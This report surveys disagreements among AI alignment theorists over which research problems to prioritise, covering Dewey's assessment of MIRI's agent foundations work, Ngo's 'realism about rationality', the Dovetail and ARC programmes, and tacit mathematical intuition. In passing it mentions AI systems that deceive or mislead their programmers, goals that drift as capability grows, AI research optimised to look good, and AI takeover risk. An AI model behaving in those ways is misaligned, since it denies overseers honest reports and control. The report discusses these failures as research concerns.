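# Disagreements over which theoretical alignment problems matter, and what the history of mathematics offers for settling them

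## What the disagreement is about

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Some alignment researchers work mainly with definitions, proofs and mathematical models, and these theorists disagree about which problems should be worked on first. This report calls such disagreements priority disputes, though historians of science use that phrase for quarrels over who discovered something first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also uses "priorities" to refer to where research effort should go.

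Since the 2010s, researchers have disagreed about whether to look for a mathematical theory of agents (anything that forms beliefs, makes decisions and pursues goals) or to study the neural networks that companies are training now. Those who want such a theory think that nobody can safely build a machine cleverer than humans without first understanding what reasoning and goal pursuit are. Their opponents suspect that the theory would describe idealised agents that nobody will ever build.

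Researchers can agree on aims and still disagree about which theoretical problems matter. The Singapore report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats research on AI systems that resist oversight as critical. A theorist who studies agents and an experimenter who studies neural networks could both endorse that priority and still do quite different work.

### Alignment and its theoretical branch

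In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The Alignment Research Center uses a narrower notion, intent alignment, which concerns what a system is "trying" to do. The aim is to train powerful models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise manipulate and deceive people.

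Both definitions are hard to satisfy because of how modern AI is trained. A neural network is a program made of a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training procedure changes them little by little until the program's outputs score well, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. A developer can therefore know that a network answers test questions correctly without knowing why. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) puts this ignorance at the root of the alignment problem. Someone who does not know why a network works cannot predict which changes in its inputs will make it fail.

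Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing needs to be supplemented with theory, citing an experiment in which a search algorithm had to produce an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A smarter system would have more such unexpected solutions available, so they wanted a formal understanding of why a system should behave well outside the test. Theory can also take less work than testing. Theorists at the Alignment Research Center are unsatisfied with a proposed method if they can tell any plausible story in which it eventually breaks down, which lets them rule out most proposals on paper. They acknowledge that they may miss methods that exploit structure in realistic networks.

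Three research programmes come up again and again in these disputes.

*Agent foundations* is the search for a mathematical account of reasoning, decision and goal pursuit in agents. Its typical questions concern idealised cases, for example how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent, or about mathematical facts it has no time to prove. In the 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called its programme of this kind highly reliable agent design (HRAD). A research group called Dovetail now takes a similar approach. A sympathetic essay, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, contrasts the group's deep mathematical approach with merely following empirical gradients towards more capable systems.

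*Prosaic alignment* is research that assumes people will build advanced AI with methods like today's machine learning. Christiano argued for it in 2016 and thinks his guesses at the time about advanced AI describe 2026 well. Most of the work is experimental. For example, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) calls for ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what users intend, and does not accept that alignment is missing only "one clever idea".

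*The search for mechanistic explanations* is a mathematical programme about real networks. Its researchers want to predict what a network will do by analysing its workings, as a physicist might work out where billiard balls tend to end up without watching a thousand games. The programme doesn't fit neatly into either theory or practice, because it shares the prosaic assumption about what AI will look like but depends on unproved mathematical hopes.

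The theoretical programmes in dispute are small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that between one and ten full-time staff work on the search for mechanistic explanations, compared with more than 500 who work, "in some sense", on improving models by adjusting their outputs in training. The figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, but a programme that small can double or end if a few people change their minds.

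### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was for years the main centre for agent foundations research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then realised that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem, and the institute shifted its focus to that problem. By its own account, MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018. Today it focuses mainly on public outreach and calls for a halt to AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

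Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also in Berkeley, in 2021, and returned in 2026 as its executive director. ARC is the main organisation searching for mechanistic explanations. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says that ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract, even for an AI safety organisation.

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has given money to both. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists it among donors who have given at least $500,000, and the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* puts its grants to ARC at over $260,000 by July 2022. Its staff compare causes by importance (how many are affected and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money the cause already attracts) and tractability (how much progress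 additional money would bring). Disputes over priorities have practical consequences for a funder, because money granted to one programme is not available to another.

### Four claims inside one

"We should work on this first" sounds like a single opinion. For a piece of theory it contains at least four:

- The *truth claim*: the conjecture holds, or the theory that the researchers seek exists. For agent foundations this means that good reasoning obeys general laws that somebody could write down, and is not an endless heap of special tricks.
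- The *applicability claim*: the theory will describe the AI systems that people build.
- The *necessity claim*: other research will not do the same job.
- The *tractability claim*: researchers can solve the problem in the time available.

The nearest published precedent is Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (2022), which reviews the arguments for and against HRAD and finds that the participants were often unclear about what they disagreed on. The paper writes the case for the programme as a logical expression, which requires that AI safety matters, that the rival programme of machine-learning safety looks unpromising, and that at least one of several claims about the theory of rationality holds. One such claim is that a precise theory exists *and* that people can use it to help align an AI. The existence of the theory corresponds to the truth claim, its use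 (roughly) to applicability, and the weakness of the rival to necessity. The expression has no separate term for time, which is a reason to add the tractability claim.

Critics who reach the same verdict may have very different reasons. Rice and Manheim report that the safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be precise enough to build on, whereas Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, mainly doubted that even a precise theory would help with real systems. Evidence that the theories can be made precise enough could persuade Shah without changing Dewey's mind.

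People can agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about which problems matter. Suppose two researchers, Asha and Bruno, read a proof that any agent meeting four stated conditions will never choose to rewrite its own goals. They check it together and find no gap. Asha wants to spend the next three years extending the theorem because she expects training to push advanced systems closer and closer to the four conditions. Bruno would rather spend the three years measuring networks. He expects real networks to meet the conditions only approximately, and he notices that the proof fails if even one condition is slightly violated. A second theorem from the same four conditions wouldn't help settle this, but a version that tolerated small violations might, since they disagree about how closely real systems will meet the conditions.

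### What one intuition can do to the total

Rough numbers make the structure easier to see. Suppose that Bruno gives the truth claim a probability of 0.8, applicability 0.4, necessity 0.5 and tractability 0.3. (The figures are purely illustrative.) The chance that all four hold is

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.048,

or about one in twenty. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the claims before it. With T, A, N and S for truth, applicability, necessity and solution in time, and a vertical bar for "given that", the product is

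P(T) × P(A | T) × P(N | T and A) × P(S | T and A and N).

The conditions are easy to forget. Suppose Bruno had estimated his 0.3 for tractability without assuming that the theory exists. That 0.3 would already include his doubt about truth, because nobody can find a theory that does not exist. His estimate given that the theory exists would be 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and multiplying the original 0.3 by 0.8 would count the same doubt twice.

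Researchers can also overestimate tractability. Christiano expects that if existing methods fail, the period afterwards will be chaotic, and immediate threats will take up much of people's scarce attention. If he is right, a researcher who pictures an ordinary, quiet research career will estimate tractability too high, because the cases that count are the ones in which the other research has failed.

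Suppose Asha accepts all of Bruno's numbers except applicability, which she puts at 0.9. Her product is 0.108, more than double his. A third colleague, who differs only in putting applicability at 0.1, gets 0.012, a ninth of Asha's figure. Asha can give some reasons for her 0.9, but they probably won't fully account for her confidence in it. The rest comes from a tacit intuition, a judgement that a person makes with confidence but cannot fully put into words or derive.

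The total alone also doesn't show where people disagree. Someone slightly more hopeful than Bruno about everything might say 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, which also gives 0.108. That person and Asha would agree about what to fund, but they might not be able to have a useful discussion about why.

A problem can still be a high priority when the product is small, because priority also depends on the size of the benefit and on what else the same people could do. Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which is an estimate of something close to the necessity claim. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Counting smaller benefits along the way, he thinks ARC's next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%, and he still thinks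 very few other opportunities are as good. Rice and Manheim found wide agreement that the field should pursue several approaches at once, so in practice people mostly disagree about where the next researcher or grant should go.

### Why the deadline matters

Pure mathematicians can wait decades for an answer, because a conjecture that one generation fails to prove will be just as true, and just as interesting, when the next generation tries. Alignment researchers have less time, because even a beautiful theorem about how to build a safe system may help no one if they prove it after somebody has built an unsafe one.

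Soares and Fallenstein wrote when smarter-than-human AI seemed likely to be decades away, and they chose problems whose solutions they expected to be useful whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. Estimates of the time remaining have since shrunk. Arb Research collected the dates by which the leaders of large AI companies expect AI to do all AI research and development. The stated dates ranged from mid-2027 to 2035.

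Time pressure can change research priorities, as MIRI's history shows. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that the institute's existing research directions would bear fruit in time. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had become even more pessimistic about technical alignment work paying off in time unless policy gave the field longer. Someone could share this concern about time and still think that a theory of agents exists, applies to real systems and has no substitute.

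But a short deadline does not always count against theory. Christiano expects that even a successful effort to buy time would probably yield "months or years rather than decades", and he concludes that people should do the hard conceptual thinking now, because they will do it badly during an emergency. He also chose a programme that might fail quickly. If ARC's approach is wrong, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

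How much mathematics can be done in the time left depends on whether people or AI do it. Language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to speed this up, which should raise anyone's estimate of how tractable the work is. However, Christiano worries that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop", work optimised to look good in the short run. Soares and Fallenstein had a related concern in 2014. They chose problems that they thought people could not safely delegate to a machine, because they considered it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is.

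## The argument over agent foundations

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of highly reliable agent design (HRAD), MIRI's programme of agent foundations. He was trying to work out how much Open Philanthropy should support the programme, but he had trouble finding out why MIRI thought it so important, and he often left conversations with MIRI's staff without clearly stated reasons. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, consulting MIRI and their own technical advisers. None of the detailed versions seemed to capture MIRI's views well, and Open Philanthropy's staff did not find them very persuasive or even very understandable, so Dewey used a simpler argument instead.

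Dewey thought MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good track record on AI risk, and some of them commented on his draft before he published it. Even without hostility between them, he and the researchers could not identify exactly what they disagreed about, and other people have been trying to do so since.

### The case in four steps

Dewey understood HRAD as an attempt to describe basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Its researchers ask, for example, how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choices, or how it could trust a successor with far more computing power without simulating everything the successor will do. Ideally, they would produce a full description of an agent, ignoring how much computing power it would need, and a rigorous explanation of why no other description is satisfying.

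His version of the case for this work has four steps:

1. Advanced AI systems will have a huge impact on the world, and in many plausible cases nobody will be able to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
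4. Designers who lack such a description are therefore likely to make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

None of the steps involves a particular way AI could go wrong. On this reading, people should do HRAD research because understanding a thing protects them against problems they have not thought of. Dewey compared this research to basic science, which has often turned up important truths nobody could have predicted.

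He agreed with much of this. He accepted that a mistake in the design of some systems could be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no description of an advanced AI system that made them confident in it. He also shared MIRI's dissatisfaction with existing formal accounts of reasoning, such as Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that predicts in this way with unlimited computing power. But someone can believe that designers need some description of what their system is doing and still doubt that HRAD will supply it.

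### What Dewey's numbers mean

Dewey tentatively put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI systems at about 25%. He could find no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were already close to what HRAD was meant to produce, and nobody seemed to have applied them to real systems either. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI hoped for much more than inspiration from HRAD.

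He also worried that practical machines, which can only approximate an ideal method of reasoning, might lack the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even if a theorist could describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the description might not help anyone predict how the network will fail. Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the machine learning of 2017.

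HRAD also had few strong advocates among AI researchers, and an outside review of MIRI's papers had been unfavourable. Given these doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that HRAD, if it reached a high level of maturity, would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. That estimate assumed relatively little other alignment research. He lowered it to about 10% assuming a reasonable amount of other research, and thought this lower figure should guide decisions.

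The other research Dewey had in mind was mainly what he called learning to reason from humans. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. A harmful decision would then have to result from a chain of steps that people endorsed. The system could also consult people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey relied heavily on Paul Christiano, who had argued that such a system would not need a perfect grasp of human wishes, since even a vague understanding is enough to rule out killing the user. Dewey thought there was about a 75% chance that this and other research was more promising than HRAD.

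It is tempting to multiply the 20% by the remaining 25%, which gives 5%, half of Dewey's final figure. But the 75% answers a different question, because a less promising programme may still have something to add. Dropping from 20% to 10% means that, in the cases where mature HRAD would have helped on its own, Dewey gave it about an even chance of still helping alongside other work:

0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10.

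(This assumes that HRAD would never help alongside other research unless it would also have helped alone.)

Both the 20% and the 10% are also conditional on HRAD reaching maturity. Of the four parts of a priority claim, Dewey estimated probabilities for applicability and necessity and took truth and tractability as given. If the programme had, for example, a one-in-three chance of maturing in time, his 10% would fall to about 3%. Reporting that "Dewey gave HRAD a 10% chance" therefore makes him sound more optimistic than he was.

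Even so, he was excited to support at least some of the work. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make more of a difference there. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether HRAD would apply, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. MIRI's researchers were also far more hopeful than he was. They had thought hard about the problem, and he believed it would be a mistake to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth.

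Dewey said that attempts to use complete axiomatic descriptions on real systems would be most likely to raise his estimate of HRAD's applicability. Few people in these disputes have been so specific about what would change their minds.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, called the four steps a decent summary but amended the third. He did not think every minor flaw would be catastrophic or that the code for an advanced AI would have to be free of bugs. He worried about early design decisions that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. That choice was still causing security holes decades later.

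Soares also wanted less emphasis on unknown problems. He wrote that MIRI often thought about failures it considered easy to foresee, but that it picked research problems whose solutions should help with many failures at once, rather than one problem for each failure. His example was logical uncertainty, an agent's uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not had time to work out. MIRI had no particular disaster in mind that would happen if developers failed to understand logical uncertainty. But any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have it, and Soares expected that people would need a broad understanding of such reasoning to direct it toward the right goals.

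This puzzled Dewey, because Soares had said that MIRI focused on foreseeable kinds of failure but had then given an example of a problem chosen without considering any concrete failure. Dewey asked for one or two failures that some HRAD topic would address.

Soares answered that a system might fail in several ways. It might steer towards extreme solutions or have an incentive to mislead its programmers. Its objective might also match the intended one while it was weak, then diverge from it as it grew more capable. He did not link any of these failures to a particular HRAD problem, and said there was usually no simple link. Instead, he argued that better theory would help people understand the first advanced systems in general, which would make them more likely to deal with problems such as deception. Dewey said he would think about it more so that he could respond well.

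Soares's way of choosing problems is reasonable. A biologist can study how cells divide because it should help with many cancers, without matching each experiment to a tumour. But the biologist can also point to patients, and to drugs that came out of earlier work on cell division. Soares's example was probability theory. He thought its principles had proved useful in machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. Dewey wanted an example closer to HRAD and did not have one. Their disagreement about applicability depended on how much each of them trusted this analogy.

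### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tried to name the underlying intuition. He called it "realism about rationality" and explained it with two scientific concepts. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is essential to understanding biology, but biologists can't do the same with it because it depends on practically everything about an organism and its environment. Realists about rationality think that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness.

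People with this mindset find it natural to think, for instance, that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal way to make decisions. They tend to see contradictory preferences as a serious defect, even when the contradictions never seem to harm the person who has them. Ngo did not say that all these ideas were false. He was fairly optimistic about describing the world with mathematics but less optimistic about describing intelligent thought that way, because the examples he could see (humans, animals and neural networks) were all messy. He acknowledged that human intelligence copes with many situations it did not evolve for, which might suggest a general principle. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and we don't conclude from this that fitness has a simple formula.

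A conversation with a friend about morality prompted Ngo to write down these ideas. Ngo said that people could accept some contradictions in their moral preferences. The friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 (3 × 17) is prime and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo thought morality was more like having tastes in food. The friend then argued that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if he were scaled up to be far more intelligent. Ngo doubted this, and doubted that there was any one correct way to scale him up. He later struggled to work out what he had meant. Both had firm views about a mind that nobody has observed, and they hadn't derived those views from anything.

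By 2020 Ngo preferred a narrower statement of the disagreement, which was how much we can learn about the AI systems we are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. This is a considerable change, because a theory of perfect reasoners could exist and be beautiful, which would satisfy the truth claim, yet be useless for understanding the first dangerous machines if they were too far from perfect.

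In a 2025 comment, Ngo wrote that his position had shifted dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had once criticised. He even thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He mentioned no theorem or experiment in the comment that had changed his mind, but when a reader asked for an explanation, he pointed them to some of his other writing.

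### Three cases that sound alike

Ngo's phrase caught on, but some of the people it was meant to describe did not recognise themselves in it. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, has "something like" in its title because people disagree even about what the disagreement is. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, Rice (2020) tried to sort this out by describing several "worlds". Each world contains one case for HRAD, which might be MIRI's real motivation, and the cruxes on which a critic would reject it. A crux is a belief that would change someone's verdict if it changed.

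Rice relied on a distinction between precise theories, which people can build on through two or more further levels, and imprecise ones, which support at most one. HRAD would need two levels, since its results would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to produce the advanced AI. Physics is the usual example of a precise theory, and psychology of an imprecise one. One commenter objected that every extra level loses some accuracy, even in physics. In the commenter's view, physicists can move between levels because they know how much accuracy they are losing, while economists who start from psychology mostly don't. This seems a better distinction, because a theorist could then show that a theory is precise by working out the size of its errors.

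The three cases have different goals.

*Deconfusion* means becoming less confused about things like agency and counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would happen if one acted differently). Its supporters think that people will struggle to align a system while they lack the concepts to describe what it is doing, and that the resulting theory need not be precise. Rice and Manheim attribute this case to several people at MIRI. They quote the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, who rejected something very like Ngo's realism. He did not think there was "a true rationality out there in the world", but he worked on agent foundations because he was still confused.

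*Precise specification* is more ambitious. Researchers would find a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Eliezer Yudkowsky once wrote that success in AI research in general would take enough mastery to "build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands".

*Prediction* means having a theory that takes any agent, including one that somebody else has trained by methods nobody understands, and says roughly how it will act. Rice explained the difference from precise specification in logical notation. Let P(x) stand for "we can understand and predict how the system x will act in a satisfying way". For precise specification, researchers need

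∃x P(x),

meaning that there is at least one advanced system for which P holds. For prediction they need

∀x P(x),

meaning that it holds for all of them. A single well-understood design would be enough for the first statement and would leave the second wide open.

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for HRAD on the grounds of prediction, although they thought some critics, perhaps including Dewey, had been arguing against that case. The exception was John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who said he was mainly working towards prediction. He expected the problem to be solvable and did not think HRAD's priority depended on it.

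In a 2020 reply to Rice, Ngo said that he had criticised HRAD on a couple of occasions and later realised that the people working on it did not base their case on the point he was attacking. He was very excited about deconfusion, but he did not expect precise technical research to lead to an imprecise theory, and he wanted more cognitive science and less logic.

The logical expression in the 2022 paper grew out of a shorter one in Rice's essay. With letters for the parts, the shorter version is

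M and (I or (F and U) or R).

M means that the rival research on machine-learning safety is not promising, and I means that even an imprecise theory helps with alignment. F means that someone can find a precise theory, U means that people can use it for alignment, and R means that someone can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. Two people who agree about M may still have to discuss the other four claims. If they reject I, accept F and reject U, for example, the truth of the expression still depends on R. But if M is false, the whole expression is false regardless of the other four. The quickest way to end the argument might therefore be to find out whether ordinary machine-learning safety works, which nobody can do by studying idealised agents.

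The formula makes M look simpler than it is, because a rival can be promising and still leave gaps. A commenter on Rice's essay suggested starting from the research that the mainstream AI community will have finished by the time it can build a human-level machine, then finding the least extra research it would need to build an aligned one. By this test, the best problem to work on now is one that people already know how to attack and that is likely to be part of that extra research. HRAD could be the best choice as one ingredient among several, without providing a blueprint for an agent. This is a good definition of necessity, though it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the minimum.

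### Whether experiments would help

The argument resumed on 17 August 2025, when Alex Altair (2025), who leads the research group Dovetail, explained in *Agent foundations* why he had no experiments planned. His work consists of reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He wrote that questions about experiments feel like being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype.

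He had several reasons. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and creating one for an experiment would be far too dangerous. Existing AI models do not show the phenomenon he wanted to understand. He also did not think he lacked data. Chemists needed experiments because everyday observation was consistent with too many theories of matter. With AI, Altair argued, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what follows from them. He believed that what people know already determines the answers, just as axioms and definitions determine whether a conjecture is true. His model was the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out without running experiments.

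The comparison with conjectures has a weakness, which Altair more or less points out himself. The truth of a conjecture is settled only once its definitions are fixed, and he wrote that agent foundations researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Until they choose, there are no axioms to determine the answer, and they will presumably choose partly by looking at agents.

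The longest critical comment came from someone whose account now appears as "anonymous" and who does not work on AI safety. The commenter pointed out that Altair does have agents to study. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents. Current AI models are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agentic, and experiments on them are cheap. The commenter asked why anyone should expect the theory to apply to the first powerful AI systems if it doesn't describe either humans or current models. Soares himself expects the first minds that people build to be a terrible mess with no cleanly separated goal. The commenter also said it isn't known how far, or in which respects, the systems that people want to align behave like agents, and that finding out would require observing them. More broadly, the commenter complained that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to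 be useful and forget the rest.

Altair replied that the critic had taken him too literally. He had used the word "experiments" to mean something like training a neural network, and he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. Once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for ways to use it. He did not have such a theory yet, so there was "not really anything to check". He had been working on it for a little over three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more.

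This narrows the disagreement between Altair and the critic to one of timing. Both think the theory must eventually be tested against evidence, and Altair told another commenter that he wants it to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But the critic has a point that Altair's reply does not answer. If the theory will eventually cover current systems, observing them could help him choose his definitions now. Altair's best defence is that it is easy to run experiments that sound relevant but teach nothing, and that a researcher without a clear question will mostly run those.

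Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, offered an actual test. Language models can pick up a pattern from the text they are given without further training, and Wyeth had predicted that they would do this reasonably well on data from the distribution that Solomonoff induction uses. He reported that they apparently do. He also mentioned Peter Bloem's finding, which he had not yet looked into, that first training a model on a similar task makes it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth called the connection very loose.

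Eight years earlier, Dewey had named Solomonoff induction as a theory that nobody seemed to have applied to real systems, so these results should carry some weight with him, though probably not much. He wanted to see a theory of this kind explain or prevent a problem, and knowing that a network resembles an ideal predictor is far from enough to predict when it will deceive someone.

### The groups in 2026

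MIRI no longer has an agent foundations team. Its leaders considered giving the researchers a new focus or hosting them as an independent group, but decided to part ways with them, as MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter. A staff member who thought it was good that the work existed explained in the discussion that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. MIRI (2025) planned to spend a median of $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million on research, mostly on governance. Alignment research is now a fairly small part of its work, according to its *Research* page.

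MIRI turned away from alignment research because it expected the work to come too late. This reason concerns tractability, since MIRI's leaders have not said that a theory of agents is impossible or would be useless. One reader asked why an organisation that wants to halt AI development would drop the research that a halt would make time for. A MIRI staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders lacked hope in agent foundations in particular. So lack of time may not be the whole explanation.

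The field has carried on in smaller groups. Supporters set up a network on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but it raised relatively little money, and the researchers mostly applied for funding individually. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for about 35 places at a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency, the third in a series, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Dovetail runs a research fellowship, and one of its fellows, Santiago Cifuentes, is trying to extend theorems about which agents must contain a model of the world they act in.

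Far more money is going to a broader kind of theory. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and lists agent foundations among many areas that interest it. Its founders hope to apply some of the field's ideas to existing language models. They also write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier, which is close to what Dewey observed in 2017. Their main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Dewey's old employer. The grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is twenty times MIRI's planned budget for 2026, although none of it has to go to agent foundations.

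Dewey favoured learning from humans, which he thought suited the direction of AI research, and in one respect that choice has held up well. Resolution calls reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, today's primary alignment technique. Dewey had something similar in mind, but he also wanted people to approve the steps of the reasoning. Resolution's founders started it because they doubt that the AI companies' methods will give anyone confidence before a superintelligent system is trained. Like Dewey and MIRI, they are arguing about what is necessary.

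### Which of these disagreements are mathematical

The table sorts the disagreements by which part of the priority claim they concern. The last column describes what a proof could contribute.

| Disagreement | Part of the claim | What a proof could do |
|---|---|---|
| Does good reasoning follow compact general laws? | Truth | A lot, once people agree on what would count as such laws |
| Would the theory describe real AI systems? | Applicability | Show what follows if a system meets certain conditions |
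| Would an imprecise theory still help engineers? | Applicability | Very little |
| Will learning from humans do the job without it? | Necessity | Perhaps expose a flaw in a particular method |
| Can researchers find the theory without experiments? | Tractability | Only show it was possible, by someone succeeding |
| Is there enough time? | Tractability | Nothing directly |

Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, argued that HRAD research might do harm by making AI more capable sooner, and gave this as a reason for having stopped. Rice and Manheim count this objection among the general arguments against the programme. It does not fit in the table because Dai could accept all four parts of the claim and still want nobody to do the research.

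Only the question about general laws is clearly about mathematics, and nobody has yet stated it mathematically. Ngo's contrast between momentum and fitness describes what he expects a theory to look like, but a mathematician could not try to prove or refute it. "A precise theory of rationality" has much the same problem, because Rice's definition depends on what people later manage to build with the theory.

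Cifuentes's question about world models is much smaller, and people can work on it in its current form. Suppose someone proves that every agent able to achieve a range of goals must contain a model of its surroundings. Dewey could check the proof and accept it without giving up any of his doubts. He would then ask whether the AI systems companies build can achieve that range of goals, and whether knowing that they contain such a model helps anyone make them safe. He could investigate the first question by testing the systems.

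## What tacit mathematical intuition is and when to trust it

MIRI may have had reasons that Open Philanthropy's long search failed to find. People often know things they cannot explain, but they are also often sure of things that are false, and they can't tell the two apart by how sure they feel. Deciding how much a theorist's hunch should count therefore requires evidence other than the theorist's confidence, such as how the theorist could have learned to make that kind of judgement.

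### Knowing without being able to tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that people can ride a bicycle with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule that a rider who starts to tip should steer towards that side, in a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. He added that nobody can learn to cycle by taking this rule to heart.

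Polanyi explained this by saying that people rely on many clues while paying attention to something else. He cited an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw one of those syllables, but they could not identify the syllables when asked. Polanyi thought scientific intuition worked in the same way and was fallible, calling it a workaday skill for guessing, "with a chance of guessing right".

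A judgement is a tacit intuition if it can be true or false, the person relies on it, and the person cannot give reasons that would justify relying on it that much. Suppose someone shows Asha a lemma (a small theorem that helps to prove a larger one) and asks whether it is true. If she says yes only because she has to answer, and would not bet on it, she is guessing. If she says she likes it because it is short and symmetrical, she is expressing a taste, which no counterexample could refute. If she is sure and could dictate a proof, she has a reason that she has not written down. She has a tacit intuition if she is sure enough to bet on the lemma, but the only reason she can give is that it resembles others that turned out to be true.

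A judgement about which problem matters can be any of these, or a mixture. A theorist who enjoys elegant problems may take that enjoyment as a sign that the problems are important.

When someone can't explain an intuition, it can be hard to tell whether they have no reason for it or just haven't put the reason into words. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers then questioned them about particular incidents and found a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Other nurses later learned these cues from a training programme. But the researchers could ask about babies who had turned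 out to be ill, and nobody interviewing an alignment theorist would have confirmed cases like these to ask about.

Polanyi thought that people also choose research problems tacitly. An online note, *more Meno*, quotes his book *The Tacit Dimension*, which describes seeing a problem as sensing a hidden connection and calls the problem good if what one senses is true. A reply, *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, disputes that tacit knowledge is needed to explain how scientists recognise problems. Either way, Polanyi's test of a good problem covers only whether what one senses is true, not whether it is applicable.

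### What Poincaré used intuition for

Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, argued that mathematicians need logic to be certain and intuition to discover anything. Logic alone leaves them with many valid steps and no way to tell which ones lead to the goal. He compared this to a chess spectator who knows only the rules and can confirm that each move is legal but can't tell why the player made it.

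One of Poincaré's examples was Felix Klein, who wanted to know whether a certain kind of function always exists on a certain kind of surface. Klein imagined the surface as a sheet of metal with two of its points connected to a battery. A current would have to flow, and the way it spread over the metal would define the function. Poincaré was sure Klein knew that this was only a sketch, but thought Klein probably still found in it "a kind of moral certainty."

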